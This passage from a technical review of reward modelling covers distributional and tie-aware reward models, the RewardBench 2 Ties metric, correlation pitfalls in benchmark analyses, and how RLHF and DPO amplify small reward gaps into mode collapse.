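5. The response with the higher mean is the predicted winner. A pair looks divisive if $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$ is small, with $\lambda$ chosen on a separate set of 500 examples.

Ignoring $\rho$, suppose responses A and B have the same mean. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of raters will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If both are 1.5, it predicts that 19% will call a tie, 24% will significantly prefer A, and 24% will significantly prefer B. A single-score model gives A and B equal scores in both cases.

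Zhang and colleagues used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each model identified divisive pairs, those on which raters strongly diverged. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher divisiveness score than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For single-score models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of divisiveness.

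| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, trained on label shares | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Shares of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The best distributional model on each dataset had an AUROC about 0.16 higher than the standard model trained on majority labels, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a model with an AUROC of 0.62 still ranks a divisive pair below an agreed one 38% of the time. The MultiPref test has only 74 strongly diverging pairs, so the standard error is about 0.04. The distributional model is clearly better than guessing, but the single-score models are hard to distinguish from it.

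An earlier method by Siththaranjan and colleagues also predicts means and spreads, but it learns only from which response won. In the same tests it reached an AUROC of 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and its accuracy fell to 53.3% and 57.4%. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* explains that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted winners and their probabilities unchanged, so win-or-lose data can't determine the size of the spread. The fixed cut-offs for ties and slight preferences help because the same doubling would change the predicted share of ties.

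A developer can't use the cut-offs to judge whether a response is acceptable, because they still apply only to differences between scores. The model in the last row of the table is more promising, because it predicts what share of raters would give each response a 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. A developer could add the shares for 4 and 5 to estimate how many people would accept the response. Zhang and colleagues instead used the probability of extreme scores, 1 or 5, to find divisive responses.

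The researchers applied this model to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. For 21 of them, some language models complied and others refused, and another 8 were underspecified. This suggests that what the model learned applies beyond its own test set, although the researchers did not count how often such cases occur among ordinary WildBench prompts.

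A different way to fix the scale is to ask whether each response clears a low bar and a high bar. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* proves that the two answers determine both the mean and the spread. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of raters for whom a response clears the bars $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the corresponding points on a standard bell curve, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

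For example, if the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of raters think a response clears the low bar and 50% the high one, then $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. An accept-or-reject question is one such bar, so acceptance judgments could supply the information that comparisons lack.

The experiments, though, used scores from an existing reward model or an AI judge instead of human acceptance judgments, and the bars were set at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. An 8-billion-parameter mean-and-spread model trained on MultiPref reached 78.3% accuracy on RewardBench without the extra labels and between 80.7% and 83.1% with them. Part of this gain may come from copying a stronger model, since the reward model that supplied one set of labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench.

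A bell curve also has only one peak, while raters may split into those who accept a response and those who reject it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a distribution over ordered scores, which can have several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) tests a similar model on the individual HelpSteer2 labels. The model's predictions had several peaks more often where the human ratings disagreed more. The position of the peaks is as important as their number, because peaks at 4 and 5 would matter much less for acceptance than peaks at 1 and 5.

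### Labels for ties and slight preferences

Developers who have only one rater per pair can't compute vote shares, but they can let that rater answer "slightly better" or "tied". Liu and colleagues convert these ordinal labels to numbers for use in the vote-share loss. A clear win for the first response counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a clear loss as 0. For a tie, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so the model isn't trained to rank one response above the other.

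The method assumes that the labels average out to the share of people who prefer the first response. If 80% prefer it, 60% of raters could answer "better" and 40% "tied", which averages 0.8. But if that 80% prefer it only slightly, everyone may call a tie, and the average would be 0.5. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. That makes the number meaningful, but it changes the question from what the rater thinks to what other people think.

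An existing reward model generated all the labels in their experiments, so no human rater had to follow these rules. Most of the gain in accuracy on RewardBench came from allowing ties. A model with 1 billion parameters reached 76.7% with only wins and losses, 80.2% with ties added, and 81.0% with five levels. The figures for a second model, with 2 billion parameters, were 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%.

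The researchers also kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and replaced some of the wins and losses with ties.

| Share of training pairs labelled as ties | RewardBench accuracy, Llama-3.2-1B | RewardBench accuracy, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

A model trained only on ties learns nothing about quality, because giving every response the same score fits the data perfectly. Replacing up to three-quarters of the clear preferences with ties made little difference to accuracy but a large difference to confidence. Without ties, the smaller model picked the better response in 92% of pairs like those in its training data, but its loss against the labelling model's probabilities was 1.04, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by always answering 50%. With 25% ties, the loss was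 0.33.

Other methods use the strength of a preference without treating it as a share of people. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. In the table, $d$ is how much higher the preferred response scores than the other, and the numbers in the middle column are ordered from the strongest preference to the weakest.

| Method | Loss for one label | Best gap for the weakest preference |
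|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(d-m)$, with $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 | No limit |
| Scaled loss | $-m\log\sigma(d)$, with $m$ = 3, 2, 1 | No limit, but a weaker push |
| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$, with $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Ordinal regression | $-\log[\sigma(b-d)-\sigma(a-d)]$, where the label covers gaps from $a$ to $b$ | The middle of the band |

Afsharrad and colleagues propose ordinal regression, which divides the possible gaps between two responses' scores into bands, one for each label, including a band around zero for ties. It learns the boundaries together with the scores. If "slightly better" covers gaps from 1 to 2, that label is most probable at a gap of 1.5, so training stops widening the gap there. Training widens the gap without limit only for the strongest labels.

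The researchers trained three base models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on two benchmarks. Ordinal regression with symmetric bands beat all three older methods in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, a modest advantage in picking the winning response. It also predicted the strength of preferences more accurately. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs with seven possible labels, it came within one level of the correct label 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for models trained by the older methods and given bands after training.

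Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their model picked the wrong response, it scored that response an average of 0.50 points above the right one, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the training penalises wide bands and so keeps all the scores on a smaller scale. Halving every score would halve the average wrong lead without correcting any errors. The drop in errors from 433 to 282 is better evidence of improvement.

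In another test, they shifted labels by one level. The RewardBench average hardly changed, even when they shifted every label. They attribute this to the learned bands, which can absorb a systematic shift. The result also suggests that RewardBench accuracy is a poor way to check whether a model has learned the difference between a tie and a slight preference.

### Margins that grow with agreement

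Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found an early sign in *Beyond the Binary* that reward models do worse when a prompt has several correct answers. They drew 150 response pairs from six datasets and asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The annotators also judged that 106 of the prompts allowed several correct answers and 44 only one. A widely downloaded reward model's predictions correlated with the averaged estimates at 0.57 for prompts with several correct answers and 0.80 for prompts with only one.

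People divide more evenly when several answers are correct, so the values span a narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation even if the predictions are no worse. But the model's average error was also larger on these prompts, at 0.26 compared with 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the narrower range can't be the whole explanation. Unfamiliar data may explain some of the difference. On the datasets the model was trained on, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.84.

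To improve the model, Padmakumar and colleagues asked Llama-3 70B to judge each training pair ten times. If $k$ of the $n$ judgments favour the first response, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2},$$

so a 10–0 split gives 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and a 5–5 split gives 0. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(d-m)$. Compared with ordinary training, this pushes harder on pairs where the judgments agree. It doesn't hold contested responses together, because at a margin of 0 the loss is the ordinary one and still favours an ever wider gap.

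With the margin, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The gain is small relative to the uncertainty, since the original correlation was based on 106 pairs and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.69. Most of the gain came from the two datasets the model had not seen in training, which contributed only 34 of those pairs. The human figures are also estimates of what other people would choose, so they don't measure how many people accept each answer.

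Later work supports using preference strength but raises doubts about using margins to do so. In Afsharrad and colleagues' comparison, none of the older methods won consistently, and fixed margins beat ordinal regression in some combinations but lost in others. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues avoid setting margins by hand in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025). They ask which of two preferences is stronger, then require the reward gap for the stronger one to exceed the model's current gap for the weaker one.

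They built this into DPO and took the answers from AI-generated scores in UltraFeedback. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the model was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the nearest baseline at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. When they paired preferences at random, so that strong ones appeared more often as the stronger one, accuracy was lower, but the model's gaps tracked the score differences best and it wrote better text. Training a model to rank close pairs correctly can therefore worsen something the developer cares about more, such as the quality of its writing.

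### When to drop close pairs

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the best case for discarding close pairs, in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a first reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ranked the pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then used each reward model to tune a language model and had GPT-4 compare the tuned models' responses with the preferred ones in the dataset.

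| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, best random subset | Win rate, best large-gap subset | Share of pairs kept in that subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The theoretical argument concerns datasets with one label per pair. Training on a single label in favour of a response treats the share $p$ of people who prefer it as 1, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is off by $1-p$. This error is 0.05 when 95% of people prefer the response and 0.5 for an exact tie. Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the losses. They also calculate that estimating $p$ to within 10 percentage points takes up to 97 ratings for a close pair, far more than most developers would pay for.

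The errors on close pairs partly cancel. If each label comes from a randomly chosen rater, some labels will favour one kind of response and some the other, and over many similar pairs their average effect on the reward model is correct. Close pairs then add noise, which more data would also reduce.

The experimental gains are large enough to take seriously, but they are probably smaller than the table shows, because each subset figure is the best of several sizes tried on the same test prompts. For Mistral, the best random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which suggests how much picking the best size and chance can contribute. Performance fell when the researchers kept too few pairs, and they suspect the remaining preferences were too simple.

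Filtering barely changed how often the reward model picked the right response, but it raised "calibrated accuracy", which Lin and colleagues compute from the probability the model gives to the preferred response. Larger gaps between the two responses' scores raise this number when most of the model's choices are correct, so it can improve because the model has become more confident, even if it is no better at telling good responses from bad ones.

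These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, where models trained on many ties did well, but the two studies used different labels. In Lin and colleagues' data, each close pair had a labelled winner, often an almost arbitrary one, while Liu and colleagues labelled theirs 0.5. Both results would make sense if close pairs do harm mainly when their labelled winner is arbitrary. Lin and colleagues did not make the natural comparison of keeping the close pairs and labelling them 0.5.

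Large gaps are also a poor guide to agreement. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, single-score models had gaps about as large on strongly diverging pairs as on agreed ones. A filter that keeps large gaps could therefore remove many harmless ties and keep many of the pairs where people disagree most, with the outvoted response still marked as rejected. When GPT-4 judged a sample of Lin and colleagues' pairs 12 times each, its answers were more consistent where the gap was larger, but repeated answers from one model don't show whether different people agree.

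Dropping close pairs makes the most sense when the developer has one forced choice per pair, several responses per prompt, and plenty of other data, and only wants to find the likely winner. If a pair has several labels, or a rater has marked it as a tie, the developer can keep it and label it accurately. Dropping a comparison between two good responses leaves the reward model without direct evidence that they deserve similar scores.

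## Reward models tested on questions with several good answers

Even without tie labels, a reward model might learn from other prompts to give good answers similar scores. Two benchmarks test this on trained models, regardless of the labels used in training. One has questions with a known set of correct answers, and the other has open-ended prompts with ratings from many people.

### How the Ties score works

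Every item in the original RewardBench has one better response, so the benchmark can't test how a model scores two equally good ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a part called Ties to test this. It has 102 of the new benchmark's 1,865 prompts. The researchers wrote the Ties prompts with help from AI models and checked the answers by hand. One prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. In the other five parts, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and a model has to score the correct one highest.

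The Ties score combines two conditions:

1. Every correct answer scores higher than every wrong answer.
2. The gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

Here is an example with invented scores.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Green | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Violet | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
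| Pink (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest correct score minus highest wrong score | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Highest correct score minus lowest correct score | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Both models rank the answers correctly, but only Model 1 meets the second condition. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Model 2's scores imply a 98% chance that a person prefers red to violet, but only a 73% chance that they prefer violet to brown. For Model 1, the figures are 62% and 92%.

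The second condition matters when a developer uses the scores to tune a language model. With Model 2, switching from "violet" to "red", both correct, raises the reward four times as much as switching from the incorrect "brown" to "violet". Malik and colleagues want a language model to gain more reward from becoming correct than from giving less varied correct answers.

A model can pass without treating correct answers as equal. If it scores two correct answers 10 and 7 and a wrong one 0, it meets both conditions, yet the three-point gap implies that 95% of people prefer the first correct answer to the second. The condition compares two gaps because reward models use different scales, so no fixed number of points would count as "close" for all of them.

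The second condition also gets harder as the number of correct answers grows. According to Ai2, which maintains the benchmark's code, some Ties prompts have 20 or more answers to score. If a model's scores for correct answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 1.7 points for three correct answers and 3.7 points for twenty. The same model could therefore pass on a question with few correct answers and fail on one with many.

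The published score is a weighted average of the two conditions, but the paper doesn't give the weights. A model that meets the second condition on a prompt also meets the first. If the weights were equal, a score of 80 could mean that a model met both conditions on 80% of the prompts and neither on the rest, or that it met the first on every prompt and the second on only 60%.

### Scores on Ties

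Malik and colleagues list 21 leading models, with Ties scores from 67.2 to 90.6. Some do much better or worse on Ties than their overall position suggests.

| Model | Average of all six parts | Rank by average | Ties score | Rank by Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 1 | 81.2 | 10 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 3 | 90.6 | 1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 6 | 72.9 | 18 |
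| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 11 | 88.3 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 14 | 67.2 | 21 |

With only 102 prompts, a simple pass rate of about 80% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so scores of 81 and 83 are practically the same. The 15-point gap between the second Skywork model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model is too large for chance alone to explain.

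LMUnit and Claude are judge models. On most of the benchmark, a judge can compare four responses at once. Ties prompts have too many answers for that, so Ai2's code makes the judge rate each answer separately. Malik and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10 and found that judges often give several responses to a prompt the same rating. Such coarse ratings help if the judge gives every correct answer a 9 and every wrong one a 3. But if even one wrong answer also gets a 9, the judge fails both conditions.

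Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. A model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices, but its Ties score was a weaker predictor. They explain that none of these tasks directly tests the skill that Ties measures. Another reason is probably that only the top-scoring response counts. Model 2 would pick "red", which is as correct as anything Model 1 could pick.

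*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, May 2026) reports newer Ties scores. Skywork's second-generation reward model scored 83.1 on Ties, again below its average of 86.4 for the whole benchmark. The other scores come from small judge models that score every answer against criteria a model has written for that question. The table compares criteria from Qwen3-8B before and after the researchers trained it to write them.

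| Judge applying the criteria | Ties score, untrained criteria | Ties score, trained criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3 | 82.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32.5 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.2 | 22.1 |

Better criteria helped three of the four judges a great deal, although the judges had not changed. Li and colleagues found that training made the criteria more concrete, with the share that included a specific expected value rising from 6.9% to 19.3%. This may explain much of the gain on Ties. A judge that checks an answer against a list of the seven colours of the rainbow should give red and violet the same score, while a judge that decides how good the answer is may favour one of them. The results for Mistral-7B show that the benefit depends on whether the judge can use the criteria.

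All of these judges are either small or date from 2025, so the scores don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

Some other 2026 papers report no separate Ties score. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops reusable instructions for judges and tests them on RewardBench 2 without the Ties part, because it "does not fit our evaluation setting". The judges must choose the best of four responses, and a question with several correct answers has no single best one. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) gives only an overall RewardBench 2 score. A separate Ties result would have been especially informative because its model predicts a distribution of scores.

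Leaving out the Ties part can change which model scores higher. In Malik and colleagues' results, the 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model is 0.7 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the average of all six parts, but 3.4 points behind on the average of the five parts other than Ties. A developer who compares only the five-part averages would choose Claude, which is worse at treating correct answers alike.

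### Agreement with human ratings on open-ended prompts

Questions like the one about the rainbow have answers that anyone can check. Most prompts with several acceptable responses are harder to check, and *Artificial Hivemind* tested models on these too. The study averaged the 25 INFINITY-CHAT ratings for each response to get a human score, then measured how closely it correlated with the scores from six reward models and four judge models. The reward models were among the highest-ranked on the original RewardBench, and the judges included GPT-4o and versions of Prometheus, an open model built for judging.

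The researchers first calculated the correlations for all responses, then repeated the calculation on two kinds of subset:

- **Similar quality.** For single responses, they removed those with outlying ratings. For pairs, they kept the 60% to 95% that the most raters had called similar in quality.
- **High disagreement.** For single responses, they kept the 2% to 16% with the most widely spread ratings. For pairs, they kept the 60% to 95% with the most disagreement.

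Correlations fell for both reward models and judges on both kinds of subset, and they still fell when the researchers chose the subsets in other ways. They argue that current reward models give different scores to responses that people rate about equally, which would teach a language model to overvalue one of them.

That may well be true, but a correlation can't show it, because it ignores the size of the differences between scores. Suppose three responses have average human ratings of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2. One reward model scores them 2.02, 2.01 and 2.00, and another scores them 0, 3 and 6. The first has a correlation of −1 with the human ratings and the second +1. Yet the first set of scores does less harm when tuning a language model, because it gives the responses nearly equal scores, as it should, while the second scores the third response much higher than the others. The Ties score would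 capture this difference because it uses the size of the gaps.

### Why a narrower range lowers the correlation

There is a second problem with the result for responses of similar quality. As in Padmakumar and colleagues' comparison, the narrower range can lower the correlation by itself. Suppose a reward model's score is the average human rating plus a random error. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2}},$$

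where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings and $\sigma_e$ is that of the error. If a researcher keeps only responses with similar ratings, $\sigma_h$ falls while $\sigma_e$ stays the same, so $r$ falls too.

The effect can be large with the filter in *Artificial Hivemind*. It removes ratings that lie more than $k$ times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) outside that middle half. The researchers varied $k$ from 3 down to 0.5. If the human ratings followed a bell curve and the correlation for all responses were 0.50, the filter would have these effects:

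| Filter | Share of responses kept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| $k = 1.5$ | 99% | 0.49 |
| $k = 1.0$ | 96% | 0.45 |
| $k = 0.5$ | 82% | 0.37 |

The model makes errors of the same size in every row. Real ratings on a five-point scale won't follow a bell curve exactly, so the actual effect could be smaller or larger.

The same objection applies to responses that raters disagree about. A response can average close to 5 only if nearly everyone gives it a 5, so responses with widely spread ratings tend to have averages nearer the middle. Those averages are also less precise. If 25 people spread evenly over the five scores, the standard error of their average is 0.28 points, compared with 0.10 if their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true averages of the widely spread responses have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, even a model that predicted every true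 average perfectly would correlate at only about 0.73 with the measured averages.

The smallest subset, the most contested 2% of the 750 rated responses, contains only 15. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8.

For pairs, the measure of disagreement has a further weakness. It is

$$1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}},$$

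where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of raters who prefer each response and $C_{\text{tie}}$ is the number who call a tie. If 12 raters prefer one response, 12 prefer the other and one calls a tie, the result is 0.5, the highest possible value. But if all 25 call a tie, the result is also 0.5. A pair that everyone finds equally good therefore counts as being as contested as one that splits the raters in half. The "high disagreement" pairs may largely be the same as the "similar quality" pairs.

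The main text of *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't discuss the narrower range. Its alternative ways of choosing subsets don't solve the problem, because any method that selects responses of similar quality reduces the variation in quality. The correlation coefficient is Pearson's in the text and Spearman's, which uses ranks instead of raw values, in the figure captions, but both tend to fall when the range narrows.

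For a fairer comparison using the existing ratings, the researchers could split the 25 raters into two groups and correlate the groups' average ratings for each subset. If agreement between the groups falls as much as agreement between models and people, the models aren't unusually bad at judging these responses, but if it falls much less, they probably are. The researchers could also report the average size of the models' errors, which doesn't shrink merely because the range of ratings does. Padmakumar and colleagues found larger errors on prompts with several correct answers, which gives some reason to expect that part of the decline on INFINITY-CHAT would remain.

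### Whether single-winner labels are to blame

Even if reward models do score equally good answers too far apart, neither benchmark shows that training on a single winner is the cause. The models differ in size, base model, training data and method, and nobody changed the labels while keeping everything else the same.

Malik and colleagues trained a set of reward models that offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison. All of the models used the Bradley–Terry loss and pairs with one chosen and one rejected response. The pairs came from about 270,000 judgments by GPT-4o in the Tülu 3 project and from 80,000 pairs that Skywork selected from existing datasets.

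| Base model | Ties score, Tülu data | Ties score, Skywork data | Ties score, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning | – | – | 54.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised tuning | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before instruction tuning | – | – | 71.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

The scores in the last column range from 54.1 to 87.6 with the same labels and loss. So single-winner pairs don't prevent a model from doing well on Ties, and the base model makes a large difference. Adding more such pairs also raised the score in every row where a comparison is possible. Each figure comes from the best of several training runs, so the scores are somewhat inflated, and luck may account for part of Qwen's jump to 87.6. The labels could still do harm that this table can't show, since no model in it learned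 from ties.

Training for longer on the same pairs had mixed effects. With the supervised Tülu 3 model and the Tülu data, three passes through the data instead of one raised the Ties score from 51.7 to 58.2 at a moderate learning rate, but lowered it from 40.3 to 31.1 at a learning rate about seven times higher. In theory, either result is possible, because longer training on single-winner pairs can widen the gap between correct and wrong answers, which raises the score, or the gaps among correct answers, which lowers it.

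*EvoLM* also reports higher Ties scores after single-winner training. Li and colleagues rewarded the model for criteria that led a judge to score one response well above another. In many pairs, the response treated as better simply came from a later stage of the language model's training. No pair was labelled a tie, but the Ties score with the Qwen3-8B judge rose from 20.3 to 82.2.

Models that predict a range of scores do not clearly perform better either. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which predicts several points of the distribution of scores for each response, got 83.2 on Ties. Skywork's ordinary reward model with a Gemma 2 base of the same size got 82.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which predicts a mean and a spread, got 76.5. But these models also had different training data, so it is hard to tell from their scores how much predicting a distribution helps.

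A direct test would train the same base model three times on the same prompts. The first dataset would label an accepted alternative as rejected, the second would leave it out, and the third would mark it as tied with the winner. If single-winner labels cause the problem, the third model should have the best Ties score and the first the worst.

A simpler first step would be to run the Ties part of RewardBench 2 on the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained with different shares of tied pairs. This would be quick, since Malik and colleagues report that the full benchmark takes about eight minutes for a typical model with 8 billion parameters.

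## Effects on fine-tuned language models

Developers train reward models mostly to tune language models, so the tuned model's output is what matters in practice. Even when the scores of two answers differ only slightly, tuning can make the model almost certain to give the higher-scoring one.

### From a score gap to a probability

Reinforcement learning raises the average score of a model's responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$, the objective is

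$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the tuned one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned model's responses, and is zero if the models are identical.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best solution. Treat the probability of each response as a free choice, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so for every response

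$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

with the same constant $\lambda$. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's score, and rescales the results. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and response A scores 0.5 points more than response B, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same gap means only 62% of people prefer A.

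The table shows how often the tuned model would choose A over B if the starting model were equally likely to write either.

| Score gap | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.41 (best fit to a 3–2 vote) | 60.0% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 0.50 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 0.69 (best fit to a 2–1 vote) | 66.7% | 80.0% | 99.9% |

Keeping every rater's vote does not ensure that the tuned model will still produce both responses. Tuning with a reward model that fits a 2–1 vote perfectly still multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 1,024 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Majority labels from three raters per prompt, which widen the best-fitting score gap to 1.05, would multiply them by about 36,000. In practice the two tuned models would behave almost identically. The tuned model reproduces the vote only when $\beta$ is 1 and the starting odds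 are even. The value of $\beta$ is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

The factor of 148 applies to two particular texts. A model can suggest a dinner invitation in thousands of ways, so making one of them less likely matters little. The harm comes when the reward model scores every dinner suggestion 0.5 points below every card suggestion, because the odds of suggesting dinner rather than a card then fall by the same factor. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so these figures describe the optimum of the objective rather than the model that training usually produces.

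Equal scores don't produce equal probabilities. Suppose the starting model recommends a card 20% of the time, a dinner 2% of the time and something worse otherwise. If the card and the dinner get the same high score, the tuned model will recommend the card about 91% of the time and the dinner 9%, because tuning preserves the ten-to-one ratio between them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) concludes that the objective itself reduces variety, whichever algorithm optimises it, and proposes rescaling the rewards so that the optimum gives substantial probability to every kind of high-scoring response.

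*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward causes the collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that equally rewarded outcomes become equally likely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a practical reason: a real model often can't match the ideal distribution, but it can easily learn to write one valid answer every time, and a small $\beta$ favours that solution.

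### What DPO does to an accepted response

DPO aims at the same optimum but rearranges the formula above so that the language model's own probabilities stand in for the scores. The score gap between A and B, called the reward margin, becomes

$$d = \beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)},$$

and the loss for a pair in which A is "chosen" and B "rejected" is $-\log\sigma(d)$.

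Suppose a developer enters the card as chosen and the dinner as rejected, although two of the three raters accepted the dinner.

1. Before training, the tuned and starting models are identical, so $d$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69.
2. Each update raises the probability of A relative to B. The size of the push is proportional to $\sigma(-d)$, which starts at 0.5.
3. When $d$ reaches 0.5, the loss has fallen only to 0.47, but with $\beta$ at 0.1 the odds of A against B are already 148 times what they were.
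4. The push is still 0.38 at that point, so training continues to widen the margin.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. It can therefore fall even when both responses become less likely, provided the rejected response's probability falls faster. The probability they lose shifts to other texts, possibly ones no rater has seen.

If a share $\gamma$ of people prefer A and the data reflect that share, the ideal DPO model satisfies

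$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

An even split leaves the starting odds alone. A single label sets $\gamma$ to 1, and then no finite ratio is large enough.

### Adding ties to DPO

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the Bradley–Terry formula in DPO with two models that allow ties. The Rao–Kupper model (1967) assumes that people call a tie when the difference is too small to notice. The Davidson model (1970) makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of each response's chance of winning.

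| Model | Probability that A wins | Probability of a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | $\sigma(d-\alpha)$ | $(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$ |
| Davidson | $1/(1+e^{-d}+2\nu e^{-d/2})$ | $2\nu e^{-d/2}$ times the probability that A wins |

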